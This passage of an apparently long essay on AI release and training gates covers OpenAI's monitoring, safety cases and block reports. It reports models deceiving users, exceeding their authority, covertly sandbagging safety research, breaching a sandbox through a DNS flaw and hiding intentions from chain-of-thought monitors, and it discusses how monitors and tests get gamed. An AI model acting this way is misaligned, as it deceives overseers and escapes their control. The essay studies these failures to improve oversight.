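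| Default for unresolved alerts | Sound runs affected | Real problems |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | None | 4 continue |
| Pause | 30 stop | 4 stop |
| Continue without tools | 30 lose their tools | 4 continue, but can do less harm |

The default doesn't affect how well staff tell real problems from false alarms. Switching it from "continue" to "pause" prevents four missed risks but adds 30 false blocks. The switch is worthwhile if leaving a real problem running does more than 7.5 times as much harm as a needless pause. A breach of a critical security boundary could easily be that much worse, because the team can restart a paused run but can't take back stolen data.

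Giving the staff more time would reduce needless pauses but leave real problems unresolved for longer. If they had an hour and could clear 75 of the 90 false alarms, needless pauses would fall from 30 to 15, but an unresolved real problem could cause damage for another half-hour.

The word "conclusively" matters because 30 of the 34 unresolved alerts in the example are false. If staff could dismiss any alert that was probably false, they would dismiss all 34, including the four real ones.

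The rule also takes effect only when a monitor notices something, a weakness that no deadline can fix. The monitoring relies partly on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Fortune notes that researchers, including some at Anthropic, have found that this reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to minimise the chance that models learn to hide their intentions there. If a model learns to hide them and the other detectors also miss the problem, the run continues.

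The August rule also depends on someone answering the page. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that, under OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026, a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. But acknowledging an alert is much easier than resolving it, so a developer needs a deadline for each.

### What the monitoring costs

OpenAI says this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of inference, which means running a model to produce output rather than adjusting its weights. For a training run that used $200,000 of computing a day, including $120,000 for inference, the monitoring would add about $24,000 a day, or 12% of the total. OpenAI cautions that the cost varies substantially between workloads.

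The requirement covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, uses tools. OpenAI extended it to every use of Astra that involves tools. Previously, the company had concentrated on what it considered the highest-risk work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* also points out this change.

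The developer pays for monitoring every day, even when there is nothing to find. But monitoring lets the developer run a model it isn't yet sure about, when the alternative may be to leave the chips idle. With the figures above, one idle day would cost about as much as eight days of monitoring. This comparison holds only if the monitoring works well enough to make the run acceptable.

### Restricting Astra before the tests were conclusive

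On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model can reach that level by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

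OpenAI acted on the possibility while its evidence was still preliminary, requiring its strictest security for Astra's workloads and extending the monitoring. It confirmed the classification 25 days later, on 1 September. Waiting for confirmation would have left Astra under weaker controls for those 25 days, but if Astra had turned out to be less capable, acting early would have delayed a lot of research unnecessarily.

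The precaution was right in this case, but one correct decision doesn't show how often such precautions will turn out to be needed. A company that treats every strong model as possibly Critical will rarely miss a Critical model, but it will also restrict many models below that level.

The framework already leaned towards caution when test results are hard to interpret. OpenAI treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because users may later find ways to get more out of the model. If a model might be deliberately underperforming, the testers should either find a method that overcomes this or assume a conservative upper bound on its abilities. For example, if a model solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks but the testers think it could solve up to 60%, they should judge it as if it had solved 60%.

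However, the framework has a stricter rule for Critical models, which requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. On 18 August 2026, 11 days after the Astra announcement, it had not yet made the update, and some Astra training was continuing under the new security requirements.

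OpenAI could argue that those requirements were the missing standard, but a company that writes the standard after the model exists can be tempted to fit it to the protections it already has. OpenAI could also argue, less reasonably, that a model that may be Critical isn't yet a Critical model. That argument is weak because the framework also calls for extra safeguards when OpenAI only forecasts that a model will reach the Critical level.

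OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September with some functions restricted. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. Mistakes under this arrangement are about who gets those capabilities rather than whether to release the model. A legitimate security researcher outside the group can't use the tools, which is a false block, but a much smaller one than withholding the whole model. The remaining missed risks are that a dishonest tester misuses the tools or an outsider tricks the public version into helping.

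### Blocking GPT-6.1 Astra

Restrictions were not enough for the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI scrapped. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained why. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, since it didn't always tell users honestly what it had and hadn't done. It was also more prone to exceed its authority, pressing on with tasks without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

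This was a full block, but it applied to only one candidate. OpenAI hoped to give the same base model more reinforcement learning and use it for later GPT-6 models, so much of the expensive early training may still be useful. A retrained version would go through the review gate again as a new candidate.

The evidence was also clearer than it had been for Astra. OpenAI had a direct comparison with the previous model, and the faults concerned how the new model treated ordinary users, so limiting one dangerous function would not have removed them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as normal business, since the new model wouldn't have been good for users. Blocking it was also relatively easy for OpenAI, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and customers could keep using it. The gate would face a harder test if the company had nothing else to sell.

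### When the tests look good and the testers are uneasy

In April 2025, OpenAI had unclear evidence about a GPT-4o update and chose to proceed. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the decision in unusual detail.

OpenAI's update combined several changes, including ones intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more prone to flattery, so reviewing each change separately could not have shown whether the combination was acceptable.

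OpenAI then reviewed the combined model in four ways. Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI was extending its tests to other misbehaviour, such as deception, but used those results more to track progress than to stop a release.

Experts also spent time talking to the model, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some thought its behaviour felt slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but nobody explicitly flagged it during this testing, and some of the experts were more worried about a change in tone and style. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like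 it.

OpenAI had to decide whether to withhold the update based only on the experts' impressions. It launched the update, mainly because of the positive signals from users, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared because OpenAI's A/B tests use the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had added to training. If people tend to reward agreeable answers, that preference can make a model more flattering in training and then raise its ratings in the test. The experts' unease was vague, but it didn't come from those ratings.

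The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched the early results for two days, and by Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm quickly. It began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours because reverting too fast could have caused new problems.

OpenAI then changed its rules:

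- OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems such as hallucination (making things up) and deception, even if the only evidence is indirect measurements or people's impressions and the A/B tests look good.
- Some updates will go first to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

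OpenAI's experts were uneasy about an update that turned out to be flawed. Whether OpenAI should block every update that makes them uneasy also depends on how often they are uneasy about good updates, and OpenAI doesn't give that figure. Suppose 5% of updates have a serious behavioural flaw, and experts feel uneasy about 60% of the flawed updates and 15% of the good ones. An update that makes them uneasy then has a 17% chance of being flawed. That is more than three times the original risk, but about five in six of these updates would still be fine.

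A short hold suits this situation better than a block. OpenAI could have asked the uneasy experts what seemed wrong, written some test conversations and compared the new model with the old one. It expected the update to be fairly subtle, so a few days' delay would probably have done little harm. The extra testing might not have identified flattery, but OpenAI could at least have used the experts' concerns to decide what to test.

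Under the new commitment, someone still has to decide when experts' impressions are serious enough to stop a launch, because OpenAI has not specified how many experts must object or how strongly.

### Who recommends, decides and oversees

For the dangerous capabilities covered by the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI divides the work between its Safety Advisory Group, its leadership (the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates) and a committee of its board. The leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and members serve one-year terms. The chair makes any final decision on what the group recommends.

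The group first reviews whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. If automated test results stay below their warning levels, the group may conclude that the model hasn't crossed it and recommend no further action. It can also ask for a "deep dive", such as expert testing or an outside evaluation, which amounts to a hold. For a model that has crossed the threshold, the group recommends release only if it is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. Otherwise it can ask for more evidence, stronger safeguards or a more restricted release.

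The group only makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership can decide without it. OpenAI says the group can't "filibuster", meaning it can't block a decision by refusing to finish its review. It is therefore fairly clear that leadership decides if the two disagree.

| Advisory group | Leadership | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends release | Wants to stop | The model stays in-house |
| Recommends against release | Wants to release | Release, unless the board intervenes |
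| Hasn't finished its review | Wants to release | Release, unless the board intervenes |

The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse those decisions or require a different course. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor and OpenAI board member, became the committee's chair and that Altman was no longer on it. That gives the committee some distance from the executives it oversees. The article also notes that the April 2025 framework didn't name the advisory group's members, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how independent the group's advice is.

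Board oversight works best when the board learns of a dispute before a planned release, while it can still stop it. If the board learns afterwards, it can order the company to withdraw the model, but people will already have used it.

Training follows different rules. Under the September 2026 guidelines, as 卜 describes them, a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the case for a run, and any one of them can veto it. This is a pass-all gate with people in place of tests. If three reviewers err independently and each wrongly vetoes 5% of acceptable runs, together they stop about 14% of those runs. If each would approve 30% of unacceptable runs, all three would approve only 2.7%. In practice they read the same documents and may share blind spots, so the real protection is weaker.

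A review of twelve companies' safety frameworks found that final decision rights and veto rights were unclear. OpenAI's release rule mostly avoids this problem because it clearly gives the chief executive the final decision below the board. However, it is less clear how the company's rules fit together. If the head of safety vetoes a training run for a model that may be Critical, the September guidelines stop the run, but the Preparedness Framework gives the leadership all final decisions. OpenAI should state whether the chief executive can overrule the veto.

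The documents also cover different stages. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the September guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and not to internal or external deployment. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers external deployment and only some risks of internal use. In November 2026 OpenAI required a safety review before each stage, but added that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. This wording leaves open which decisions the group sees, though unclear cases are the kind a second group ought to see.

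Anthropic and Google DeepMind also leave authority vague, as OpenAI does. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the three companies' policies and found that all of them set conditions for halting development and deployment when protections are inadequate. But the companies said only that they intended to explore accountability measures, such as oversight by boards or third parties. The conditions for halting are little use if nobody has clear authority to declare that they have been met.

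### What a safety case must show

A review gate can settle unclear cases by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed. One way to do this is to require a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The gate then holds a candidate until someone has made a convincing argument, even if the candidate has failed no tests and might pass a gate that relies on them.

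For the training runs covered by OpenAI's September guidelines, the case must deal with alignment training, containment and monitoring.

| Part of the case | What the team should be able to show |
|---|---|
| Alignment training | People and AI agents have checked the training data, repaired tasks that reward cheating and adjusted the graders to penalise it |
| Containment | Attack tests cover the sandbox, the systems that host it and every service that the model could reach |
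| Monitoring | The monitors catch a high share of known kinds of misbehaviour, and an unanswered priority alert pauses the run |

Some of the requirements are specific. The Indian Express reports that developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and set levels at which this blocks the run. Automated graders shouldn't see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because the model could then learn to write reasoning that scores well, making the monitors that read it less useful. For the containment tests, OpenAI suggests attacking the system with checkpoints from frontier training runs, once someone has analysed whether this is safe.

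The guidelines also call for tamper-proof records of agents' activity, for example in write-once storage. Otherwise, investigators might have to rely on logs that a misbehaving model had edited.

A team that wants to start its training run has a reason to write a favourable safety case. OpenAI counters this with a dissent report, in which another member of staff looks for flaws in the argument and independently estimates the risk. The training team has to respond to the report. The case then goes to the senior reviewers, any of whom can veto the run. The senior leader in charge of the run is directly responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI counts this in performance reviews.

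The board's safety committee can also see the case, and auditors get enough access to check its claims, because even a well-written argument can rest on a false one. If a team says a model has no internet access, a reviewer can judge whether that would be enough protection, but only someone who examines the network can tell whether the claim is true.

Approval isn't permanent. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company must have a plan to pause every affected run immediately. In the breach of 20 September, for example, ITHome reports that the model exploited a mistake in the configuration of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. Any other run whose safety case relied on the same restrictions would have lost part of its justification, even if its own model had not exploited the mistake. OpenAI published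 the guidelines eight days after the breach, while its most capable models were still paused.

After a serious incident, researchers should look for the cause by experiment, for instance by removing part of the training and checking whether the misbehaviour disappears. OpenAI also promises to notify affected outsiders as soon as possible and to publish the findings once the investigation ends.

OpenAI was still putting these initial guidelines into practice when it published them. thezvi was unsure they would be enough, but thought full implementation would be a huge improvement on existing practice. That seems right. The guidelines give reviewers much better material, but they don't set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, so two honest reviewers could read the same safety case and reach opposite decisions.

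### The case for discretion

Companies have good reasons to leave some decisions to judgement. A test can be badly designed, or a model can score highly by exploiting a flaw in it. For this reason OpenAI treats test results as indications and makes the final decision by "holistic judgment", which includes considering how sound the tests were. A rigid rule would block a harmless model because of a faulty test and pass a dangerous model that scored just below the threshold.

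The GPT-4o case partly supports this argument. A gate based only on the measurements would have allowed the launch, and a person with authority to act on the experts' unease could have stopped it. But OpenAI had that discretion and chose to trust the measurements. Judgement helps only if reviewers are free to reach an unwelcome conclusion, and pressure on them can make that difficult.

Discretion also lets a company respond to its competitors. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, the Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to relax its requirements. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The announcement is the most useful of these conditions, because outsiders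 can check whether it happened. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the other conditions, at a time when it has a commercial reason to relax its requirements.

A company can keep most of the benefits of discretion by making it easier to stop a release than to proceed. For example, any senior reviewer with doubts could hold a candidate for a fixed number of days. The chief executive could release it over the objection only after recording the reasons and sending them to the board. Some holds would cause unnecessary delay, so each one needs a time limit and a stated question for the extra testing to answer.

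The company still makes the final decision. OpenAI has also asked for outside limits. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. Such rules would also need defaults, because regulators too will sometimes be unable to determine a model's capabilities in time.

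## Telling people why they were blocked and how to fix it

Once a gate has blocked a candidate, the team behind it has to decide what to do next, and a fail mark alone gives it very little to go on. The team also has good reason to wonder whether the block is a mistake, as nearly three in four were in the example of a thousand candidates. A usable block report contains:

- the rule that the gate applied, including its threshold
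- the evidence and how uncertain it is
- whether the check failed or could not run
- the severity, meaning how much harm the fault could do and which activities the block stops
- the owner, a person who can answer questions about the block
- the fix, or the best guess at one
- the evidence that would clear the block
- the route of appeal for a team that thinks the block is wrong
- the time limit for a retest and for an appeal

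It helps to separate the suggested fix from the evidence that would clear the block. Testers often know what went wrong but not why, so the fix they suggest may not work. The team should be free to try a different fix but should still have to pass the same test.

### The same failure reported badly and well

The two reports below are invented. In both, a company wants to release version 8 of a chatbot, which has become worse than version 7 at refusing harmful requests. The poor report is short:

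> Version 8 BLOCKED. Safety evaluation failed (score: 0.93). Please address the safety issues and resubmit.

The team can't tell what the 0.93 measures, how far version 8 is from passing, or whom to ask. The easiest response would be to make the model refuse more requests of every kind, which might get it through the gate but would annoy its users.

A good report on the same failure might look like this:

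| Part | Invented report on version 8 |
|---|---|
| Rule | A new version must refuse at least 96% of requests in the harmful-request test. |
| Evidence | Version 8 refused 372 of 400 requests (93%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 90% to 95%. Version 7 refused 392. The biggest drop came when users spread a harmful request over several messages: version 8 refused 61 of 80, and version 7 refused 77. |
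| Did the check run? | The English test ran in full. The Spanish test did not run because the grading service timed out. It counts neither for nor against version 8, but it must run before release. |
| Severity | High. The block covers public release. Staff may keep testing version 8 on isolated computers. |
| Owner | The refusal-testing lead (name and phone number). |
| Suggested fix | Version 7's training data included refusals in long conversations, and version 8's did not. Restore them and retrain. This cause is likely but unconfirmed. |
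| What would clear the block | Version 8's replacement refuses at least 96% of 400 new harmful requests and at least 90% of 200 new ones spread over several messages. It refuses no more than 3% of 500 harmless requests. |
| Appeal | Write within five working days to the head of model evaluation, who did not run this test. The block stands in the meantime. |
| Time limit | Testers return retest results within two working days. If they are late, the head of safety takes over the case. |

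The whole confidence interval lies below 96%, so bad luck probably didn't cause the failure and rerunning the test would waste time. If version 8 had refused 380 requests, or 95%, the interval would have run from about 92% to 97%, and more testing would have been a sensible first step. The limit on refusing harmless requests stops the team from passing by making the model refuse almost everything.

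### When developers ignore correct findings

A correct finding can achieve nothing because nobody understands it. The best evidence on this comes from ordinary software. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski et al., 2018) describes the company's automatic checks for faults in code and counts a finding as an "effective false positive" if developers take no positive action after seeing it. This includes a warning about a real bug that the developer didn't understand and left alone, but not a mistaken warning that prompts a developer to make the code clearer.

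An unfixed bug does the same harm whether a check missed it or described it badly. A bad description also wastes a developer's time and makes the next warning easier to dismiss.

One of Google's checks, from 2014, covered a text-formatting function that accepts only the placeholder %s. The check warned developers who had supplied more values than placeholders. About once a week, a developer complained that it had counted wrongly. The check was right every time, because the developers had used other placeholders that the function doesn't recognise. The team rewrote the message to state that the function accepts only %s, and the complaints stopped without any change to the analysis.

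Google sets a stricter limit on effective false positives for checks that can block code. Checks that stop code from compiling (being turned into a runnable program) should have none. They must also be easy to understand and, whenever possible, come with a fix the developer can apply automatically. Checks that only comment during code review must stay below 10%. The paper's first author chose that number "somewhat arbitrarily", but it seems to satisfy developers and matches the limit for similar systems at other companies.

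Each comment that an automated check leaves in Google's code review has a "Not useful" button, and clicking it files a bug report with the team that owns the check. Reviewers can also click "Please fix" to ask the author to fix the problem. If a check gets more than one "Not useful" click for every ten "Please fix" clicks, Google disables it until its owners improve it. In January 2018, "Please fix" got more than 5,000 clicks a day and "Not useful" got 250. Authors applied about 3,000 of the suggested fixes a day.

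These clicks measure only complaints. A comment that a developer ignores without clicking is also an effective false positive, so the true rate could be much higher than the click rate.

Developers also ignore findings they understand when the problem isn't severe enough. In a week-long campaign in May 2009, Google's engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings from an older tool, FindBugs, and fixed only 640, or 16%. Many warnings described real bugs that weren't important enough to fix. Distefano and colleagues, writing about Facebook's tools, also equate false positives with reports that nobody acts on.

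Making findings easy to explain can mean giving some of them up. According to *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2019), a blog post by someone who worked on a similar tool, the bug-finding company Coverity avoids highly sophisticated analyses because developers reject error reports they can't understand, even when the errors are real. Coverity presumably misses some bugs as a result. An AI developer can't always accept missed problems for the sake of clearer explanations. If a probe of a model's internal activity detects something suspicious that nobody can explain, the gate should hold the model while a person investigates, and the report should state that the cause is unknown.

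Google's 10% limit would also be a poor rule for many AI gates. When a missed risk could cause serious harm, a gate can be worth running even if most of its blocks are false, and turning off an unpopular test for dangerous capabilities could remove the only protection against them. But Google's feedback button is worth copying, because it sends complaints to someone who can rewrite the message.

A blocked team can't ignore a finding as easily as Google's developers could ignore a comment. If the team doesn't understand the report, it may look for someone to override the block, or make random changes to the model until the test passes. Random changes are particularly bad because the one that makes the test pass may have nothing to do with the fault.

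### Separating a failed check from one that never ran

Zeloni and colleagues warn that averaging only the available results confuses "measured as bad" with "not measured". The candidate needs to change if it got a bad result, but if the result is missing, the test needs repair. A team that confuses the two could spend weeks retraining a model that had nothing wrong with it.

The AGO gate marks a question "not evaluable" only when it has no results. Either a low grade or a malformed grade from an AI judge can send a question to manual review, so the reviewer needs to know which happened. AGO attaches machine-readable reasons to every outcome except "promote". It also adds an explanatory comment when a judge's output is invalid and records when a guardrail check times out.

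Because the reasons are machine-readable, other software can act on them. It might rerun a test when the reason is "invalid judge output" but notify the developers when the reason is "score below threshold". It can also count the reasons, so if invalid outputs double in a week, the company knows to check the judge before the models.

AGO also labels each piece of evidence as observed, declared, inferred or missing, and shows how any gap affects the decision. For example, a supplier's claim that a model has no internet access is declared evidence, while a failed attempt to connect is observed. The gate saves copies of the test set and its settings with every run, so a team that appeals can examine the test it failed, even if someone has since changed it.

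Kolli and colleagues first check that a run of Thumbtack's AI data analyst is valid. They then use one set of measurements to judge whether the analyst did the job and another to find the cause of any failure. The second set helps developers choose a fix. If the analyst took a figure from the wrong source, developers can give it a ranking of approved sources. If it skipped part of the analysis, they can give it a template that requires that step.

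### Repair instructions for AI agents

The reader of a block report is often an AI agent. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that spent five months building an internal software product without writing any code by hand. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote about a million lines, and human review of its changes was optional. To keep the code consistent, the team used custom automatic checks for things such as naming, logging and file length.

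The team wrote the error messages for these checks to put repair instructions into the agent's context, the text it can read while it works. In an invented example, a bare message might be "File too long: 1,240 lines, limit 800", and a more useful one would add "Split the file by feature, keep the names of public functions and rerun the tests. Do not delete tests or comments to save space." Without the last sentence, the agent could easily satisfy the check by deleting tests.

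An agent needs a complete message even more than a person does. A person can ask a colleague about a cryptic error, but Lopopolo points out that an agent can't use a Slack discussion or a colleague's memory unless someone has put that information where the agent can read it. OpenAI's team therefore kept its documentation and plans alongside the code.

This method is plausible but has little direct evidence. Lopopolo doesn't compare how often agents succeed with and without the instructions, and the team had designed the whole codebase around its agents. He warns that others shouldn't expect the same autonomy without a similar investment. The team also kept very few blocking gates, because its agents could correct mistakes easily and waiting would have held up a lot of work. He says this would be irresponsible where changes arrive more slowly. It would also be reckless when releasing a dangerous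 model, because nobody can easily correct that mistake.

### Whether detailed reasons help people game the test

The main objection to detailed reports is that they teach people or models to pass the test without meeting its purpose. If the developers of version 8 saw all 28 requests it failed to refuse, they could train its replacement to refuse those 28 and little else.

An AI analyst's answer can look right even when its method is wrong. Kolli and colleagues asked Thumbtack's AI analyst to compare first-quarter revenue with the same quarter a year earlier. In one run, its headline figures were within about 0.3% of the experts' answer. But it had used the wrong source, and it hadn't split the change into the number of projects and the revenue per project, so it couldn't properly explain why revenue had moved. Across 30 finance runs with the more capable configuration, every answer looked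 complete and plausible, yet 15 used a source other than the approved one and 27 skipped the required breakdown. If a block report had listed only an inaccurate revenue figure, the team might have corrected the figure without fixing the method.

Written safety assessments have the same weakness. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports Amodei's call for compulsory risk assessments but doesn't know how to specify one that is hard to game. The essay's example is Anthropic, which wrote one framework to comply with SB 53, a California AI law, in addition to its own safety policy. Having two documents shows that meeting a legal requirement and explaining how decisions really get made can become separate jobs. It doesn't prove gaming, since a company may want a policy that goes further than the law.

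Reviewers can reduce the problem by explaining the requirement fully while keeping some test items private. The developers of version 8 need to know that it complies with harmful requests when a user spreads them over several messages, but they don't need the exact wording of every test. Public examples would show them what the testers mean, and the private items would show whether the fix also works on other requests. If the next version refused 99% of 400 public requests but only 93% of 400 equally difficult private ones, the gap would be too large to put down to chance, and the developers would probably have trained the model on the public requests.

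Block reports that quote failed private test items reveal those items. Testers should retire any item they reveal and keep the rest out of training data. They should also retest each repaired version on new cases, as the invented report requires.

A version that should fail can still pass by luck, even if the gate uses new test cases for each attempt. Suppose a version's true refusal rate on harmful requests is 94%, and the gate requires 96% on a new set of 400. The version has about a 5% chance of passing on any one attempt, but about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The gate should limit the number of attempts, or combine the results when a team resubmits a version without changing anything important.

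Hiding the reasons would be a much worse solution. An honest team wouldn't know what to fix, and a team determined to game the test could still learn a lot about it by submitting many versions. Secrecy also protects bad tests, because nobody outside the testing team can point out that a rule makes no sense. Withholding details is most justified when the test items are themselves dangerous, such as instructions for a biological attack. Even then, the testers can explain which requirement the model failed and show the items to a few cleared staff.

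### What the FDA tells drug companies, and what they tell everyone else

When the FDA declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a "complete response letter". FDA rules require the letter to describe the specific deficiencies the agency found and, where possible, to recommend what the company could do about them. The company can then resubmit the application, withdraw it or ask for a hearing.

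The FDA's complete response letters don't always list every problem with an application. If the data are clearly inadequate, the FDA may refuse approval before it has inspected the factory or reviewed the proposed label. A company could then fix everything in the letter and still face new objections. For the same reason, an AI gate that stops testing after the first serious failure should list the checks it hasn't run.

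The FDA can tell a company specifically why it blocked a drug because its reasons are hard to exploit. A company that learns its drug hasn't been shown to work may have to run another clinical trial, and knowing the objection doesn't make the drug work in new patients. Testing an AI model on new cases offers similar protection, though less reliably, because a model can learn to recognise a style of question.

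For many years, the public learned about these letters mostly from what companies chose to reveal. In a 2015 study in the medical journal BMJ, Lurie and colleagues compared 61 letters from 2008 to 2013 with the companies' press releases. The letters contained 687 statements about the applications, and the press releases matched only 93 of them, or 14%. Companies issued no press release for 11 letters. The FDA asked for a new trial of safety or effectiveness in 32 letters, but companies mentioned only 19 of these requests. Seven letters reported a higher death rate among people who took the drug, and only one company disclosed it.

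In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 past letters telling companies why it had not approved their drugs, with confidential information removed. That September it promised to publish new letters promptly after sending them. Investors and patients can now compare a company's account of a rejection with the regulator's. Outsiders have no such check on AI companies, and what they know about why OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra comes largely from OpenAI. An outside evaluator that recommends blocking a model could publish its main reasons and leave out anything that would help an attacker.

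### Appeals

A blocked team that accepts the finding should fix the fault and ask for a retest. A team that thinks the block was wrong, perhaps because the rule doesn't apply or the test malfunctioned, can appeal. An override lets the candidate proceed even though the block was correct under the rules. Companies should record retests, appeals and overrides separately. If a company records an executive's override as a successful appeal, people reading the record will wrongly think the block was a mistake.

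Someone who didn't make the original decision should hear the appeal, and how much weight a favourable ruling deserves depends on how much harm a missed risk would do. Suppose all 67 blocked teams in the example of a thousand candidates appeal. The appeal reviewers catch 90% of unacceptable candidates and wrongly reject 5% of acceptable ones, and their errors are independent of the original test's. They would clear about 47 of the 49 wrongly blocked candidates, but also about 2 of the 18 that were rightly blocked.

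Each freed candidate would have about a 3.7% chance of being unacceptable, which is below the earlier 9.1% threshold for blocking. That threshold assumed that a missed risk costs $200,000. If a missed risk costs $2 million, the threshold falls to 1%, and the candidates should stay blocked despite winning their appeals. The appeal process would then need new evidence, such as results from a better test, because a second opinion of this quality isn't enough.

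A developer blocked by a government can't appeal to a more senior colleague. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei's condition, set in November 2026, that the government blocks he was proposing should follow "a well-defined administrative process" to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

*The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) discusses a US government directive in June to halt foreign use of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Hendrix considers the directive further evidence that the people and companies affected need a more stable regulatory system.

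Such blocks could cost Amodei's company a great deal of money, so he has an obvious interest in being able to contest them. His demand is still reasonable, because a regulator that must write down its rule and evidence will find it harder to block a company for political reasons or to let a favoured one through.

His quoted proposal leaves the details open. A workable process could start with a written notice containing everything in the list at the start of this section, followed by an appeal to a body independent of the regulator. If the possible harm is irreversible, the block should normally stay in force during the appeal. The appeal would then need a firm deadline, because otherwise the regulator could keep a safe model off the market by delaying. If some of the evidence is classified or useful to attackers, the appeal body should see all of it and the public should get an edited version.

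## Measuring a gate's errors once it is running

The main difficulty in measuring a gate's errors is that blocked models don't go into use, so nobody finds out whether they would have done harm. Some of the faults in models that pass are discovered in use. A successful appeal shows that a team persuaded a second reviewer, but not that the blocked model would have been harmless.

A developer also won't see every fault in the models its gate passes. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures appear only when a model meets the full range of real use, and proposes having a reasoning model look for them in users' responses. But users can respond only to faults they notice. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's account of a fault that was easy to overlook. On safety research, Astra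 added unnecessary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist. OpenAI's monitors didn't flag this in most of the sessions, but its researchers noticed it. In a follow-up test with matched coding tasks, Astra met about 10% of the hidden requirements when the task looked like safety research and about 16% when it looked like work on capabilities. A developer that counted only its monitors' flags would have recorded very few of these missed risks.

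### The selective labels problem

Lakkaraju and colleagues named this difficulty the selective labels problem in a 2017 paper that used bail as its main example. A court learns whether a defendant would commit a crime while awaiting trial only if the judge releases them. D'Amour (2025) writes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that people want to improve.

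Blocked candidates can be worse than passed ones with similar test scores, because reviewers sometimes act on things that nobody recorded. An expert tester may have blocked a model because it felt slightly off, just as a judge may have noticed something in the courtroom. In such cases, using the outcomes of passed candidates with similar scores to estimate how the blocked ones would have behaved makes the blocked ones look better than they were.

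Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. Suppose a company assigns 20,000 code changes at random to two reviewers, 10,000 each. The lenient reviewer passes 9,500 changes, of which 190 turn out to be faulty. The strict reviewer passes 9,000, of which 120 are faulty. To find out whether an automatic risk score would do better than the strict reviewer, the company takes the 9,500 changes that the lenient reviewer passed, removes the 500 that the score rates as riskiest, and counts the faulty changes among the other 9,000. If there are 80, using the score would have let through fewer faulty changes than the strict reviewer did, while passing the same number of changes overall.

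In the same figures, the lenient reviewer passed 500 more changes than the strict one and let through 70 more faults. If the strict reviewer blocks everything the lenient one would, roughly 14% of its extra blocks were correct.

Contraction can't evaluate the 500 changes that even the lenient reviewer blocked. It also needs random assignment, because a reviewer who gets easier cases will look better. D'Amour discusses newer methods by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who improve on the usual shortcuts for selective labels and demonstrate their approach on criminal justice decisions. All of these methods suit code changes much better than frontier models, because a company that releases a few models a year can't assign them at random to dozens of reviewers.

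### Apple tasting

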